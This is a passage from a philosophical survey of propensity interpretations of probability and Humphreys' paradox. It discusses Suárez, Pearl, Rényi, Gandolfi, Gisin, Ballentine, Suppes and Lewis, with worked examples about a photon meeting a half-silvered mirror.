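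Suárez considers two other ways to connect the propensity with the chance. One is a conditional statement, "if the coin is fair, the chance of heads is 1/2". With the "if" of elementary logic, this is true of every unfair coin, even with 1/3 in place of 1/2. The other is a conditional probability, Pr(heads given fair) = 1/2. Suárez rejects it because the calculus would allow people to reverse it.

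He illustrates his own account with a fair coin and some radioactive material, which someone will release into the environment only if the coin lands heads. The coin's fairness gives heads a chance of 1/2. Heads then determines the chance that the material will decay in the environment within the next hour. But heads has no propensity to make the coin fair, and the notation gives no way to calculate one.

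Although the coin's fairness is outside the chance function, a person can still have a credence that the coin is fair, and can revise it when she sees heads, as with Laplace's coin. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, recommends using Bayes' theorem in this way to test hypotheses about propensities.

Suárez argues that a propensity cannot have a probability under the function it determines, partly because it would be incoherent for that probability to be zero. This reason does not rule out a probability of 1. If the fair coin's function gives the coin's fairness a probability of 1, then the probability that the coin is fair, given heads, is also 1. This means only that we are describing tosses of a fair coin, and no contradiction follows. So the index prevents a confusion, but the calculus does not need it.

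### Heads in two roles

Humphreys' contradiction concerns I and T, which are both outcomes of the set-up, and uses no probability for the source and mirror. If we put the whole set-up S in the index, his three assumptions become claims about Pr_S, and Bayes' theorem still gives Pr_S(I given T) = 1. If CI is also a claim about Pr_S, it still gives 0.8 for the same probability, so the contradiction remains.

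Suárez's own example has the same structure one step later. Suppose that the released material has a 0.1 chance of decaying within the hour. The whole arrangement then has a 0.05 chance of producing heads followed by a decay in the environment, and no chance of producing such a decay after tails. So the chance of heads, given a decay in the environment, is 0.05/0.05 = 1. Heads corresponds to reaching the mirror, and the decay corresponds to passing through it. The index blocks the step from heads back to the coin's fairness, but not the step from the decay back to heads.

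Suárez can respond by moving I into the index too. Heads already has two roles in his example, as an outcome of the toss and as the condition that determines the chance of decay. He also allows nested propensities, as when a machine has a propensity to produce a fair coin, which has a propensity to land heads. Similarly, the source has a propensity to send a photon to the mirror, and a photon at the mirror has a propensity to pass through. Humphreys' 0.5 then becomes Pr_I(T). Its inverse would be Pr_T(I), a photon's chance of reaching the mirror as determined by its having passed through. Suárez would leave this undefined, so CI and Bayes' theorem could not give it conflicting values.

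The separate functions still have to be combined to get the photon's overall chance of passing through, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which takes 0.5 from Pr_I and 0.8 from Pr_S. This calculation assumes that Pr_S(T given I) equals Pr_I(T). With that assumption, Pr_S covers both events, and its ratio for I given T is 1. Suárez can accept this result, since he writes that conditional chances "do of course exist". He has to deny only that the 1 displays a propensity of the photon that has passed through. But then CI must be false of Pr_S because of the ratio definition, as on the co-production reading. The index explains how a propensity is related to the chances that display it, but it doesn't resolve the original case by itself.

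### Propensity, chance and frequency

Suárez sets his indexed account within a distinction between propensities, probabilities and frequencies. In *Propensities, probabilities and experimental statistics*, Suárez (2017) argues that statisticians already make this distinction implicitly. Like Anjum and Mumford, he holds that nothing can explain itself. On his view, a coin's fairness explains its chance of heads, and that chance explains the frequency of heads, so the three must be distinct.

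His book illustrates the distinction with a 1927 model of epidemics that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The biology of the virus and its hosts provides the propensities, an infected person's probability of passing the virus on is a chance, and the recorded share of people who fall ill is a frequency. Suppose the chance of infection is 0.02 per encounter, an infected person meets 10 people a day, and the chance of recovery is 0.1 a day. Early in the epidemic, each case will then lead to 0.2 new cases a day, or two in all. Different weather might halve the chance of infection to 0.01 without changing the biology, and each case would then lead to one more.

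Only the frequency can be counted directly. In *Probabilistic Empiricism*, Ruyant and Suárez propose testing moderate probabilities through extreme ones. For example, one toss can give little evidence against a chance of 1/2, but a model that combines 1,000 independent tosses gives a chance of more than 0.99 that between 450 and 550 will land heads. A result outside that range would be strong evidence against the model.

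In the epidemic example, if the same biology produces different chances in different weather, the index must include the weather. Suárez accepts that scientists have to judge which features to include, and that a different choice may lead to a different set of outcomes. Ruyant and Suárez say something similar about applying any model. Someone predicting what will happen when she drops a ball holds some features fixed, such as gravity and the absence of wind, and divides the possibilities into up, down and staying at the same height. Both choices depend on her interests.

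One experimenter may hold the source and mirror fixed and treat the photon's arrival at the mirror as an outcome. Another who studies only the mirror may hold the arrival fixed. So whether arrival belongs in the index depends partly on the model. But no choice of model makes passing through the mirror a cause of reaching it. Suárez says that the asymmetry of propensities is of its own kind, need not be causal, and is built into his notation from the start. But a notation can only record an asymmetry that people already recognise.

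### Seeing a tumour and causing one

Pearl's distinction between observing an event and bringing it about gives the asymmetry a source outside the notation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention in this sense is a suitable causal process from outside the system and need not involve human action. For example, a branch falling across a beam of light can be an intervention, just as a technician blocking the beam can.

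In the invented group of 1,000 people, the probability of heavy smoking was 0.20 overall and 0.79 among those with lung cancer. Suppose that stray radiation, which strikes people regardless of their habits, gives one of them a hidden tumour. This intervention leaves her probability of being a heavy smoker at 0.20, as CI correctly implies. If we instead observe a tumour of unknown origin, Bayes' theorem correctly raises the probability to 0.79.

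The mirror is harder to deal with. The table shows how several changes to the set-up affect the propensities.

| Change | Pr(I) | Pr(T) | Pr(I given T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Clear glass replaces the mirror | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A metal plate replaces the mirror | 0.8 | 0 | No value |
| The source sends half as many photons to the mirror | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The source sends every photon to the mirror | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

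Altering the mirror leaves Pr(I) at 0.8, while observing that a photon has passed through raises it to 1. Altering the mirror is an intervention that can bring about not-T, but it cannot by itself ensure T. The plate prevents any photon from passing through, whereas clear glass guarantees only that a photon will pass through if it arrives. To ensure T, the technician must also ensure that a photon arrives, which raises Pr(I) to 1. Placing a second source behind the mirror would not bring about T, because its photons would not have passed through the mirror.

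Someone using Pearl's diagrams can formally erase the arrow from I to T and stipulate that T happens. Pr(I) then stays at 0.8, as CI requires, but the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the photon passes through the mirror without reaching it. No physical process corresponds to this, because reaching the mirror is part of passing through it.

The difficulty disappears if we replace T with the click of a detector behind the mirror. An electrical pulse can make the detector click whether or not a photon has arrived, and the photon's propensity to reach the mirror stays at 0.8. If the detector normally responds only to photons that come through the mirror, the probability of I given a click without a pulse is 1. So CI makes sense as a claim about causing clicks or tumours, and about preventing photons from passing through, but not about making a photon pass through.

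### Can an intervention have a probability?

An intervention can itself be an outcome of a larger set-up. Suppose the technician tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fit the half-silvered mirror or clear glass. The photon's probability of arriving is 0.8 in either case, and the probability of glass is 1/2 whether or not the photon arrives. This independence is symmetric and causes no trouble. But passing through (T) is evidence of glass. The probability of glass and T is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of the half-silvered mirror and T is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of glass given T is therefore 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

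Here a single function covers the choice of mirror, the arrival and the passage, and it still obeys the calculus. Humphreys defended CI by imagining a change of mirror, but this supports the independence of I from the kind of mirror, which the calculus allows. Huber argues more generally in *Intervening is Conditioning* that, in standard causal models, the probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. If he is right, the calculus can cover interventions. The important question is whether "given" introduces the intervention or the event the intervention was meant to affect.

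Isabelle Drouet, who wrote *Propensities and conditional probabilities*, took a different approach in a 2008 talk that Norton described. She attached the inverse probability to a new system with its own probability function, so nothing guarantees the independence that leads to the paradox. Of the systems in which the inverse probability makes sense as a propensity, the new one should be the most similar to the original. Norton liked the formal idea but had trouble seeing how it would work for the photon.

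He suggested the example of a sensitive detector that sometimes registers a faint signal when there is none. The probability that there was no signal, given a detection, could then be the propensity of the detector and its environment to produce false positives. Suppose that a signal arrives in 10 per cent of trials, and that the detector registers 90 per cent of signals but also gives a false positive in 5 per cent of trials without one. The probability of a detection is then 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135, and a third of detections are false. With the same detector, if signals arrive in only 1 per cent of trials, about 85 per cent of detections are false.

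Norton is right that this number is an objective feature of the detector in its environment. He worried that calling it a propensity might violate the principle that effects cannot precede their causes, and he was inclined to scorn that principle. But we can accept that the number is objective without rejecting the principle, because the number compares the tendency of the detector and its environment to produce a false announcement with their tendency to produce any announcement, and neither tendency runs backwards in time.

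### Decisions without credences

In *The propensity theory*, Max Albert restates propensities in Pearl's terms from the perspective of decision theory. He claims that this restatement also solves the reference class problem, and that people can make decisions using given propensities without adding subjective probabilities. Gillies, by contrast, relies on subjective probabilities for single cases.

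The light-bulb example shows how this could work. Before production starts, a manager must decide which factory her staff will inspect whenever a bulb fails early. Each bulb has a propensity of 0.030 to come from factory A and fail early, and 0.014 to come from factory B and fail early. A policy of inspecting A therefore has more than twice the propensity of a policy of inspecting B to send her staff to the right factory. She can choose it without asking how strongly a failed bulb tends to have come from either factory, and without forming a credence about any particular bulb.

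A manager who first considers the matter after a bulb has failed is in a different position, because the bulb has already come from A or B. She could follow the policy that would have been best in advance and inspect A, but the propensities do not supply that principle of rational choice. Albert's claim also depends on the propensity being given, and someone with a coin of unknown origin has no given propensity. She needs either credences about the coin's bias or some other rule for acting under uncertainty.

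Albert has since defended a similar view of decision theory as a whole. *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory* (Albert 2018) links propensities to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice between gambles with known probabilities. Albert thinks that, at least in simple problems, a believer in propensities would accept that following this theory is in his own interest. The corresponding claim for Bayesian decision theory seems false to him. If so, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still needs an account of what to do when propensities are unknown, which is the usual situation outside casinos and laboratories.

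Whether to treat a choice as an observation or an intervention matters most in Newcomb's problem. A player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box. Schwarz explains that the million is probable conditional on her taking only the closed box, but no more probable than before conditional on an intervention that makes her do so. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that people who disagree about what she should do differ about whether her choice is an intervention, not about how a rational person chooses. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends their approach to choices involving crystal balls and time travellers. An analogue of CI holds for the player if her choice is an intervention, because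 it then cannot alter the probability of what is already in the box.

### How much does this concede to Humphreys?

Schwarz concludes that "if we stop equivocating, there is no paradox here", whereas Suárez calls Humphreys' paradox "the definitive objection" to identifying propensities with probabilities. Both separate set-ups from outcomes in much the same way, but Schwarz still lets Pr_S(I) measure the propensity of S to produce I, so propensities to produce outcomes are probabilities and obey the calculus. For Suárez, the probability only displays the propensity. Laggner accurately credits Suárez's account with resolving the paradox while keeping Kolmogorov's axioms, but on this account the axioms apply to chance rather than to propensity.

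Humphreys could object that he never compared set-ups, since he evaluated every propensity at the same moment and under the same background conditions. That does seem to be what he meant. But the best support for CI comes from imagining changes to the mirror, and this does compare set-ups. If CI concerns a single set-up, these changes do not establish it, and the ratio definition contradicts it.

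Humphreys has a stronger case on conditional propensities. Suppose that a conditional propensity is the strength with which one event, once it has happened, tends to produce another. A photon at the mirror has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through, but a photon behind the mirror has no propensity to have arrived there. Schwarz and Suárez agree that this quantity cannot be reversed, and both write it differently from a conditional probability. Their position is very close to what Humphreys set out to prove. They avoid his further conclusion that the probability calculus fails as a theory of chance, because each set-up's chances for its own outcomes still obey the calculus.

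The separation also leaves open how propensities combine. Suárez says that a coin loaded towards heads may interact with a stronger gravitational field, making heads even more likely. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 in the usual field and 0.7 in the stronger one. The calculus governs the probability function for each field separately, but neither the calculus nor the index provides a rule for getting from 0.6 to 0.7.

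## What rules could propensities obey instead?

Anyone who accepts Humphreys' result needs other rules for calculating with propensities. Philosophers and physicists have proposed several sets of rules since the late 1970s. Most of these sets keep non-negativity, a total of 1 and additivity, but change what can count as a condition.

### Conditionals that work one way

James Fetzer, a single-case theorist, takes a propensity to be the strength with which a particular trial tends to cause an outcome. Eells and Fetzer point out in *The Place of Probability in Science* (2010) that this strength can vary between trials if the conditions differ.

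In 1979 Fetzer and the logician Donald Nute published a "probabilistic causal calculus" based on this idea. In place of conditional probabilities it has causal conditionals, some of universal strength, where the outcome always follows, and some with a numerical strength. In outline, the assumptions about the mirror become:

- The source leads to the photon's reaching the mirror, with strength 0.8.
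- The source and the photon's reaching the mirror lead to its passing through, with strength 0.5.
- The source and the photon's missing the mirror lead to its passing through, with strength 0.

When the condition is held fixed, the strengths behave like ordinary probabilities, in that they lie between 0 and 1 and the strengths of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. Multiplying forwards along the causal path gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for reaching the mirror and passing through it. But no rule reverses a causal conditional, so Pr(I given T) has no value.

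The calculus loses Bayes' theorem and the backward half of the multiplication rule. It also excludes conditional probabilities where neither event causes the other. A die's landing on an even number doesn't cause it to land on six, so the standard probability of 1/3 for a six given an even number is not the strength of any causal conditional. A statistician who wants that number must also keep the standard calculus.

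Gillies proposed calling such a system a "non-Kolmogorovian probability theory", by analogy with non-Euclidean geometry, and *Potentiality realism* takes up the comparison. The comparison is slightly too generous to the new calculus. Geometers replaced Euclid's parallel postulate with another and derived new theorems, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, whereas deleting Bayes' theorem produces no new theorems.

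CI could serve as the replacement. Suppose a calculus allows multiplication only forwards in time and sets every backward value equal to the unconditional one. The values 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0.8 for the mirror are then consistent, because the calculus does not allow multiplying the last of them by Pr(T). But a photon that passes through would still have a propensity of 0.2 to have missed the mirror, which the set-up makes impossible, and consistency alone is a weak reason to accept that result.

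### Choosing which events can be conditions

The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a more general approach in 1955, for reasons unconnected with propensities. He wanted to handle cases such as a whole number chosen at random from all of them, where the probability of a 3 given a number from 1 to 10 is clearly 1/10 although no sensible unconditional probability lies behind it. He therefore made conditional probability basic and drew up a separate list of the events that may serve as conditions. The impossible event is never on the list. His axioms are:

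- P(A given B) ≥ 0, and P(B given B) = 1, for every condition B on the list.
- Under each condition on the list, probabilities are additive, including over infinite series.
- P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C), provided that C and "B and C" are both on the list.

For the mirror, let S be the whole set-up before the photon leaves. The list of conditions can contain S, "S and I" and "S and not-I". The third axiom gives "I and T" a propensity of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 given S, as before. If "S and T" is not on the list, the photon's propensity to reach the mirror given that it passes through is undefined. Bayes' theorem holds wherever both of its conditions are on the list, and does not apply otherwise.

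Lyon agrees that this solves Humphreys' paradox, provided that the propensity theorist also denies that backward propensities exist. A similar step deals with Milne's problem. The theorist can, for example, leave "lands even" off the list for the die, so that no chance of 1/3 needs explaining.

But even theorists who take these steps face the more general problem that Lyon finds behind both puzzles. In *Probability and Hilbert's VI problem*, Gandolfi (2015) says the difficulty is that Rényi's system has to assign values that should stay undefined.

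A third event is enough to show how this can happen. Put a detector behind the mirror that registers 90 per cent of the photons that pass through, and let D be a detection. Passing through now helps to cause something, and the propensity for D given "S and T" is 0.9. So "S and T" has to go on the list. But under every condition on the list, Rényi's axioms give a value to every event, including the earlier event I. The third axiom then requires:

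Pr(I given S and T) × 0.4 = 0.4.

The inverse propensity returns, with a value of 1. The same will happen with any event in the middle of a causal chain, because it must be a condition for what comes after it, and what came before then also has a value conditional on it. Leaving events off the list works only for events that have no effects.

In reply, Gandolfi starts from much weaker rules. A "basic probability" gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, and never gives an event a higher value than another event that contains it. Any other rule, including additivity, is a requirement that someone adds for a particular problem. Before calculating, they must check that at least one model satisfies all their requirements together. Gandolfi calls a set of requirements that passes this check a "probability environment".

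Humphreys' three assumptions about the photon are coherent, but adding CI makes them incoherent. Gandolfi shows that a bookmaker could exploit a bettor who based her prices on all four. With the figures for the mirror, she would price a €1 ticket on T at 40 cents, a ticket on "I and T" at 0.8 × 40 = 32 cents, and a ticket on "not-I and T" at 0 cents. The bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the other two from her for a total of 32 cents. The payments on the tickets cancel out whatever the photon does, so she loses 8 cents. (Gandolfi's own version uses bets on two independent copies of the events.) However, Humphreys would not bet like this, because he never offered CI as a rule for credences.

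If nobody stipulates a value for Pr(I given T), the remaining requirements are consistent, and Gandolfi counts the paradox and Lyon's extension of it as solved. But those requirements then imply that the value is 1. So the formalism removes the need to choose a value in advance, which is less than Lyon's theorist wanted. Keeping the value undefined would require a separate list of outcomes for each condition, with D but not I on the list for "S and T". That is close to the indexed account, which gives each propensity its own probability function.

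### Finding another system

According to Norton, Isabelle Drouet's 2008 talk, which preceded *Propensities and conditional probabilities*, assigned an inverse propensity to a different system, the most similar one in which that propensity makes sense. Each system's propensity function obeys the probability calculus, but the proposal drops the assumption, on which CI depends, that the inverse propensity describes the original source and mirror.

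The figures may explain why Norton had trouble applying this to the photon. In a system where every photon passes through, every photon must also arrive, so the propensity to arrive is 1, in agreement with Bayes' theorem. But there are several systems in which no photon passes through. If a technician fits a metal plate and leaves the source alone, the propensity to reach the plate is 0.8. If she also turns the source slightly, she can lower that propensity to 2/3. Turning the source away completely would make it 0.

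Bayes' theorem requires 2/3. Someone who judges similarity by counting changed parts will prefer the first system, which gives 0.8. Someone who judges it by the pattern of outcomes may prefer the second, which gives 2/3. In the original set-up, a photon has a propensity of 0.4 to reach the mirror and not pass through, and 0.2 to miss it, and the second system keeps this two-to-one ratio. The second system is also the closest to the original by relative entropy, a common measure of the distance between probability functions. So Bayes' theorem can hold on this proposal, but only if we choose a standard of similarity that already agrees with it, and a propensity theorist would want a physical reason for that choice.

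### Ballentine's calculus

Some physicists keep the probability calculus unchanged but limit what counts as a propensity. *On the relation between quantum theory and probability* (2021), for example, restricts the term to cases where the experimental conditions cause the outcome.

In 2016 the physicist Leslie Ballentine, who described propensity as a form of causality weaker than determinism, published a theory of propensity that shares many of the axioms of probability but does not support Bayes' theorem. In this theory, a propensity is conditional on a physical state or preparation, such as that of the photon as it leaves the source. Propensities for mutually exclusive outcomes of the same state add, and propensities for independent outcomes multiply. But Ballentine does not use Kolmogorov's ratio to calculate conditional values that the physics does not give. He had suggested doing so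 in his quantum mechanics textbook, but he withdrew the suggestion.

In the mirror example, this means that the photon's state at the source gives the 0.8 and its state at the mirror gives the 0.5. Nobody can then obtain Pr(I given T) by inverting Pr(T given I), which is the 0.5.

Ballentine took care to show that propensities still obey the law of large numbers, which connects them with observed frequencies. Suppose an outcome has propensity p on each of n independent trials. Additivity, and multiplication across independent trials, are enough to prove that the propensity for its frequency to differ from p by e or more is at most:

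p × (1 − p) / (n × e²).

The propensity p for a photon to pass through the mirror is 0.4. In 10,000 trials, the propensity for the frequency to fall outside the range 0.38 to 0.42 is therefore at most 0.24/4, or 0.06. In a million trials, it is at most 0.0006. The proof doesn't use Bayes' theorem, so an experimenter who gives up the theorem can still test her beliefs about the mirror.

*Potentiality realism*, by the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin, takes up Ballentine's description of Humphreys' result as a validly derived theorem and restates the result as a choice: propensities can quantify indeterministic causal connections or satisfy all of Kolmogorov's axioms, but not both. Like Norton's version, the argument uses the symmetry of independence. If an effect makes no difference to its cause, the calculus implies that the cause makes no difference to the effect. In the mirror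 example, the photon's propensity to pass through, given that it arrives, would then be 0.4 instead of 0.5.

The two physicists support the premise that effects make no difference to their causes by comparing it with the standard physical principle that the choice of a measurement cannot influence the system's earlier preparation. The principle is sound, but it concerns the choice of measurement, not the outcome. Like Humphreys' imagined changes to the mirror, it does not establish CI. A physicist can accept it and still use the standard calculus for the outcomes of each measurement.

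### Propensities in an indeterministic physics

Gisin had left Kolmogorov's axioms behind much earlier, and for another reason. Gisin (1991), in *Propensities in a Non-Deterministic Physics*, wanted a calculus that contains classical determinism as a special case. He began with a system's actual properties, meaning those that an ideal test would certainly find. A vertically polarised photon, for instance, is certain to pass a vertical filter. It then has a propensity of 3/4 to pass a filter tilted by 30 degrees and 1/2 to pass one tilted by 45 degrees. Its certain property fixes all the uncertain ones. Gisin made this the definition of a propensity function, which has to satisfy three further rules:

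- The property that every system has gets the value 1.
- If two properties are both certain, then so is their combination.
- Values add up for properties that somebody can test together but that can never both be actual.

These rules assign no propensity to one outcome given another, so they give no value for reaching the mirror given a later passage. They also break the first step of the law of total probability, which divides an event into the part with B and the part without B. Every photon that passes a vertical filter would take one of the two outputs of a device that sorts photons into the two diagonal polarisations. But no photon is certain both to be vertical and to take a given diagonal output, so in Gisin's mathematics each combination is impossible and has a value of 0, even though the whole event has a value of 1.

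Gisin proved that, under his axioms, such divisions are always legitimate only if every propensity is 0 or 1, as in deterministic classical physics. A coin that obeyed classical mechanics would therefore have a propensity of 0 or 1 to land heads, not 1/2, even if nobody knew which. This departure from Kolmogorov doesn't involve cause and effect, since the vertical and diagonal tests are alternatives at the same moment. So quantum mechanics gives a reason to doubt that one classical probability function covers every test, but that reason doesn't support CI.

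Del Santo and Gisin extend indeterminism to classical physics. They argue that a finite region of space can hold only finite information, whereas a particle's exact position would usually need infinitely many digits. So they replace the later digits with propensities. Suppose that a position, in binary, begins 0.101, that the fourth digit has a propensity of 3/4 to become 1, and that all later digits have a propensity of 1/2. The particle is then between 0.625 and 0.75, with a propensity of 3/4 to turn out in the upper half of that range. On their measure, each settled digit contains one bit of information, the fourth contains 0.19 bits, and the rest contain none. In a chaotic system small differences grow, so the unsettled digits eventually affect visible events.

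In *The open past in an indeterministic physics*, Del Santo and Gisin (2022) represent the world as a diagram of events, with arrows from causes to possible effects. Each arrow has a propensity, and the propensities on the arrows from a cause to its mutually exclusive effects add up to 1. In the mirror example, an arrow with propensity 0.8 would run from the source to the photon reaching the mirror, and one with propensity 0.2 would run from the source to the photon missing it. When the photon reaches the mirror, these propensities become 1 and 0. No arrow runs back from the photon passing through the mirror to the photon reaching it, so the inverse propensity does not exist.

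In the same paper's model, the past can become open if the universe can store only a finite amount of information, because recording new events will eventually erase old ones. Once no trace remained of whether our photon had reached the mirror, the model would give each possibility a weight of 1/2, whatever the propensities had been. Del Santo and Gisin do not call these weights propensities, because they never develop into an actual event. They present the model as a toy, but if the past could become open in this way, fixity would fail for the distant past.

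Gisin has also changed his mind about what a state is. In 1991 he kept propensities out of the definition because he thought including them would make it trivial that a system's state determines its propensities. In *Potentiality realism* the state is the collection of propensities, and actual properties are those with a propensity of 1. The later view also places propensities in the system itself rather than in the whole experimental arrangement, which is closer to Peirce's view than to Popper's.

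*Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) applies these ideas to hypothetical changes to a faster-than-light viewpoint, which would reverse the order of some causes and effects. It proves that a theory allowing such changes must give up at least one of four assumptions: that information is finite, that past and future contain similar amounts of it, that the past stores memory, and that time gives causes a preferred order. Propensities matter here because they supply a direction from cause to effect.

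So far, none of this physics requires Bayes' theorem to fail. The propensities of the binary digits and the numbers on the arrows for the mirror are each compatible with an ordinary probability function. The physicists need propensities to have a direction, but the arrows could provide that without changing the calculus of outcomes.

### Two slits

The two-slit experiment seems to refute the calculus more directly. A source sends electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two narrow slits, A and B, and a screen behind it records where they land. When both slits are open, the landings form bright and dark bands. The table gives idealised figures for the percentage of electrons getting past the barrier that land on each of two small spots on the screen.

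| Spot | Only A open | Only B open | Both open, expected | Both open, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a bright band | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| In a dark band | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expected figures come from the law of total probability. If half of the electrons go through each slit, the probability of landing on either spot should be 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.01. In the dark band, opening a second slit stops electrons from reaching a place they could reach before, which should never happen under this law. Quantum theory predicts the pattern by adding amplitudes, which can be negative and cancel out, and then squaring the sum.

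The calculation uses numbers from three set-ups. The 1 per cent for slit A is the propensity to land on the spot when B is closed. The law requires the propensity to land there given that the electron goes through A while B is open, and nobody has measured that. If an experimenter puts detectors at the slits to find out, the bands disappear and the expected figures are correct, but the detectors create a fourth set-up.

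Whether the missing number exists depends on how we interpret quantum mechanics. In Bohmian mechanics, which gives every particle an exact position at all times, each electron goes through one slit. Its propensity to land in the dark band is 0 whichever slit it uses, so the law of total probability holds. On many other interpretations, there is no fact about which slit the electron used, so there are no propensities for each slit to average. The law doesn't fail within one set-up on either view.

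Popper took the experiment as his main evidence that probabilities are physical propensities that depend on the whole arrangement. Gisin accepted this hypothesis but saw no reason why propensities should obey Kolmogorov's axioms. *Potentiality realism* adds that nobody should expect the statistics of different measurements to fit into a single probability space. If they all did, each point in the space would fix the result of every measurement, and the world would be deterministic underneath. This is a good argument against using one probability function for all set-ups, but it gives no reason to reject a separate function for each.

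No such difficulty arises with the mirror, because only one route leads through it. In the variant where photons can also reach the far side another way, the two routes might interfere, and Humphreys would then need to apply the law of total probability more carefully.

### Starting from the physics

Suppes complained that Popper had given propensities no laws of their own. He wanted to derive the laws for each kind of propensity separately, from qualitative assumptions about the physical process, rather than rely on one new calculus for all of them. In his example of radioactive decay, the main assumption is that an atom's age does not affect its chance of decaying in a given period. A radium atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next century than a new one.

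Let G(t) be an atom's propensity to survive for t years. To survive for s + t years, it must survive for s years and then for t more, and the second task is no harder than if it had just begun. So:

G(s + t) = G(s) × G(t).

The only solutions that decrease steadily with time are exponential curves, apart from the extreme cases of atoms that never decay or decay at once. If half of all radium atoms survive for 1,600 years, a quarter survive for 3,200, and the propensity to decay in one year is 0.00043. One measured number and one assumption about atoms therefore fix every propensity of this kind. Kolmogorov's axioms fix far less, since they would allow any curve that starts at 1 and never rises.

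This is an attractive model for a theory of propensity, because an experiment could show that some kind of atom does age. But the derivation doesn't settle the dispute with Humphreys. The equation for G uses the multiplication rule forwards in time, where everyone accepts it. To get a full conditional probability, Suppes' method also needs assumptions about which comparisons of likelihood make sense, and someone who doubts inverse propensities will doubt the backward comparisons too. The approach also needs new derivations for coins, mirrors and viruses, and a coin toss has no law as simple as radium's.

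### Tendencies without a maximum

Anjum and Mumford depart further from the calculus, which caps probabilities at 1, by denying that tendencies have an upper limit. They represent causes as arrows that point towards or away from an effect, with longer arrows for stronger causes, and add them up. The effect occurs when the total passes a threshold, unless something interferes. The total can go well beyond the threshold, which they call overdisposing. If 10 kilograms are enough to tip a balance, 30 kilograms tend to tip it more strongly.

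Their model has a definite rule for combining tendencies, which Popper's propensities and the indexed account both lack. It also gives the tendencies a direction, because an arrow points from causes to an effect, and it contains nothing that Bayes' theorem could invert.

Propensities could have no upper limit and still be convertible to probabilities, as odds are. Odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 0.8, and odds of 99 to 0.99. But a tendency that keeps growing after the effect has become certain cannot be converted. That growth would not change the frequencies, since 10 and 30 kilograms both tip the balance every time. An experimenter would need another measure, such as how much weight on the other side prevents the tipping.

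That works for balances, but it is harder to see what it would mean for a photon with a propensity of 0.5 to pass through a mirror, since no known threshold separates the photons that pass from those that bounce off. Anjum and Mumford would need a further rule to convert the length of an arrow into a number between 0 and 1, and a theory of chance is supposed to provide that rule. Their tendencies may be a good account of causes, but they don't determine chances without it. For this reason, *Potentiality realism* requires propensities to lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for impossibility and 1 for deterministic causation.

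### More than consistency

Removing a rule easily avoids Humphreys' contradiction, but a useful calculus also has to give people a way to find propensities and use them. The philosopher Clark Glymour, whom Höltgen quotes, complained that the property proposed in propensity theories "cannot be recorded and does not necessitate or preclude any occurrence". Ballentine's proof of the law of large numbers partly answers this complaint by showing that, in a long series of trials, the frequency of an outcome is very unlikely to be far from its propensity.

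It also creates a puzzle for anyone who accepts CI. An experimenter may use the frequency of T among photons that reach the mirror to measure Pr(T given I), but may not use the frequency of I among photons that pass through to measure Pr(I given T). A calculus that treats the two frequencies differently needs a rule for which selections reveal propensities. The obvious rule is to select only by causes, but then she has to know the causes before she can measure any propensities, so she cannot use propensities to discover causes.

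Salmon's criterion of admissibility does not by itself exclude a new calculus. Höltgen cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's version, which requires admissibility with respect to "this or that" set of axioms, not necessarily Kolmogorov's. But Hájek also lists non-triviality as a criterion, which requires some values other than 0 and 1. Gisin's propensities in a deterministic world would fail this criterion, as would a theory that assigned chances only to settled events.

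A replacement also has to allow ordinary statistical reasoning. The company with two light-bulb factories needs to know that 32 per cent of its early failures come from factory B, and a doctor needs to reason from a tumour to its likely causes. A theorist who gives up Bayes' theorem for propensities can still use it for frequencies and credences. She then has two calculi and must explain how they are related, including why they always agree when the conditioning event happens before the other event.

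Finally, most proposals describe propensities at one time and explain little about how they change. A photon's propensity to reach the mirror goes from 0.8 to 1 or 0, and *Potentiality realism* acknowledges that it has no law for this change and cannot determine whether the change is spontaneous or caused by measurement. The standard calculus has no such law either, but it was never meant as a theory of physical tendencies.

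## Must objective chances be probabilities because they guide belief?

Lewis thought that chances must obey the probability calculus because of the way they guide belief. His chances are single-case propensities, so if his argument works, it applies to Humphreys' photon, and propensities need no new rules. The argument starts from the Principal Principle, according to which people should match their credences to the chances they know.

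### From credence to chance

The argument has three premises:

1. The chance of an event at a given time equals the credence that any reasonable person would have in it if she knew the complete history of the world up to that time and knew how chances depend on history.
2. A reasonable person's initial credences obey the calculus.
3. Credences that obey the calculus still obey it after conditionalisation.

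The credences in the first premise come from the initial credences by conditionalisation, so they obey the probability calculus. The chances equal those credences, so they obey it too. Lewis concluded that he had "no need of any independent assumption" that chance is a kind of probability.

Lewis derived the first premise from the Principal Principle. The history of the world and the theory of how chances depend on it together imply what the chances are, and Lewis counted both as admissible evidence. For the second premise, he relied on the familiar point that credences that break the rules of probability can make blatantly unreasonable actions look acceptable. The third premise follows from arithmetic, because conditionalising removes the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the credences in the rest until they total 1, which preserves additivity.

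The first premise is questionable. Anyone who used the non-additive tendencies of the red and green flashing device as credences would be open to a Dutch book, so a reasonable person would not do so. Lewis would infer that these tendencies are not chances. Someone who expects physics to discover what tendencies there are could infer instead that some tendencies are unsuitable as credences. So the argument shows that propensities obey the calculus if they fix reasonable credences, but not that they fix reasonable credences.

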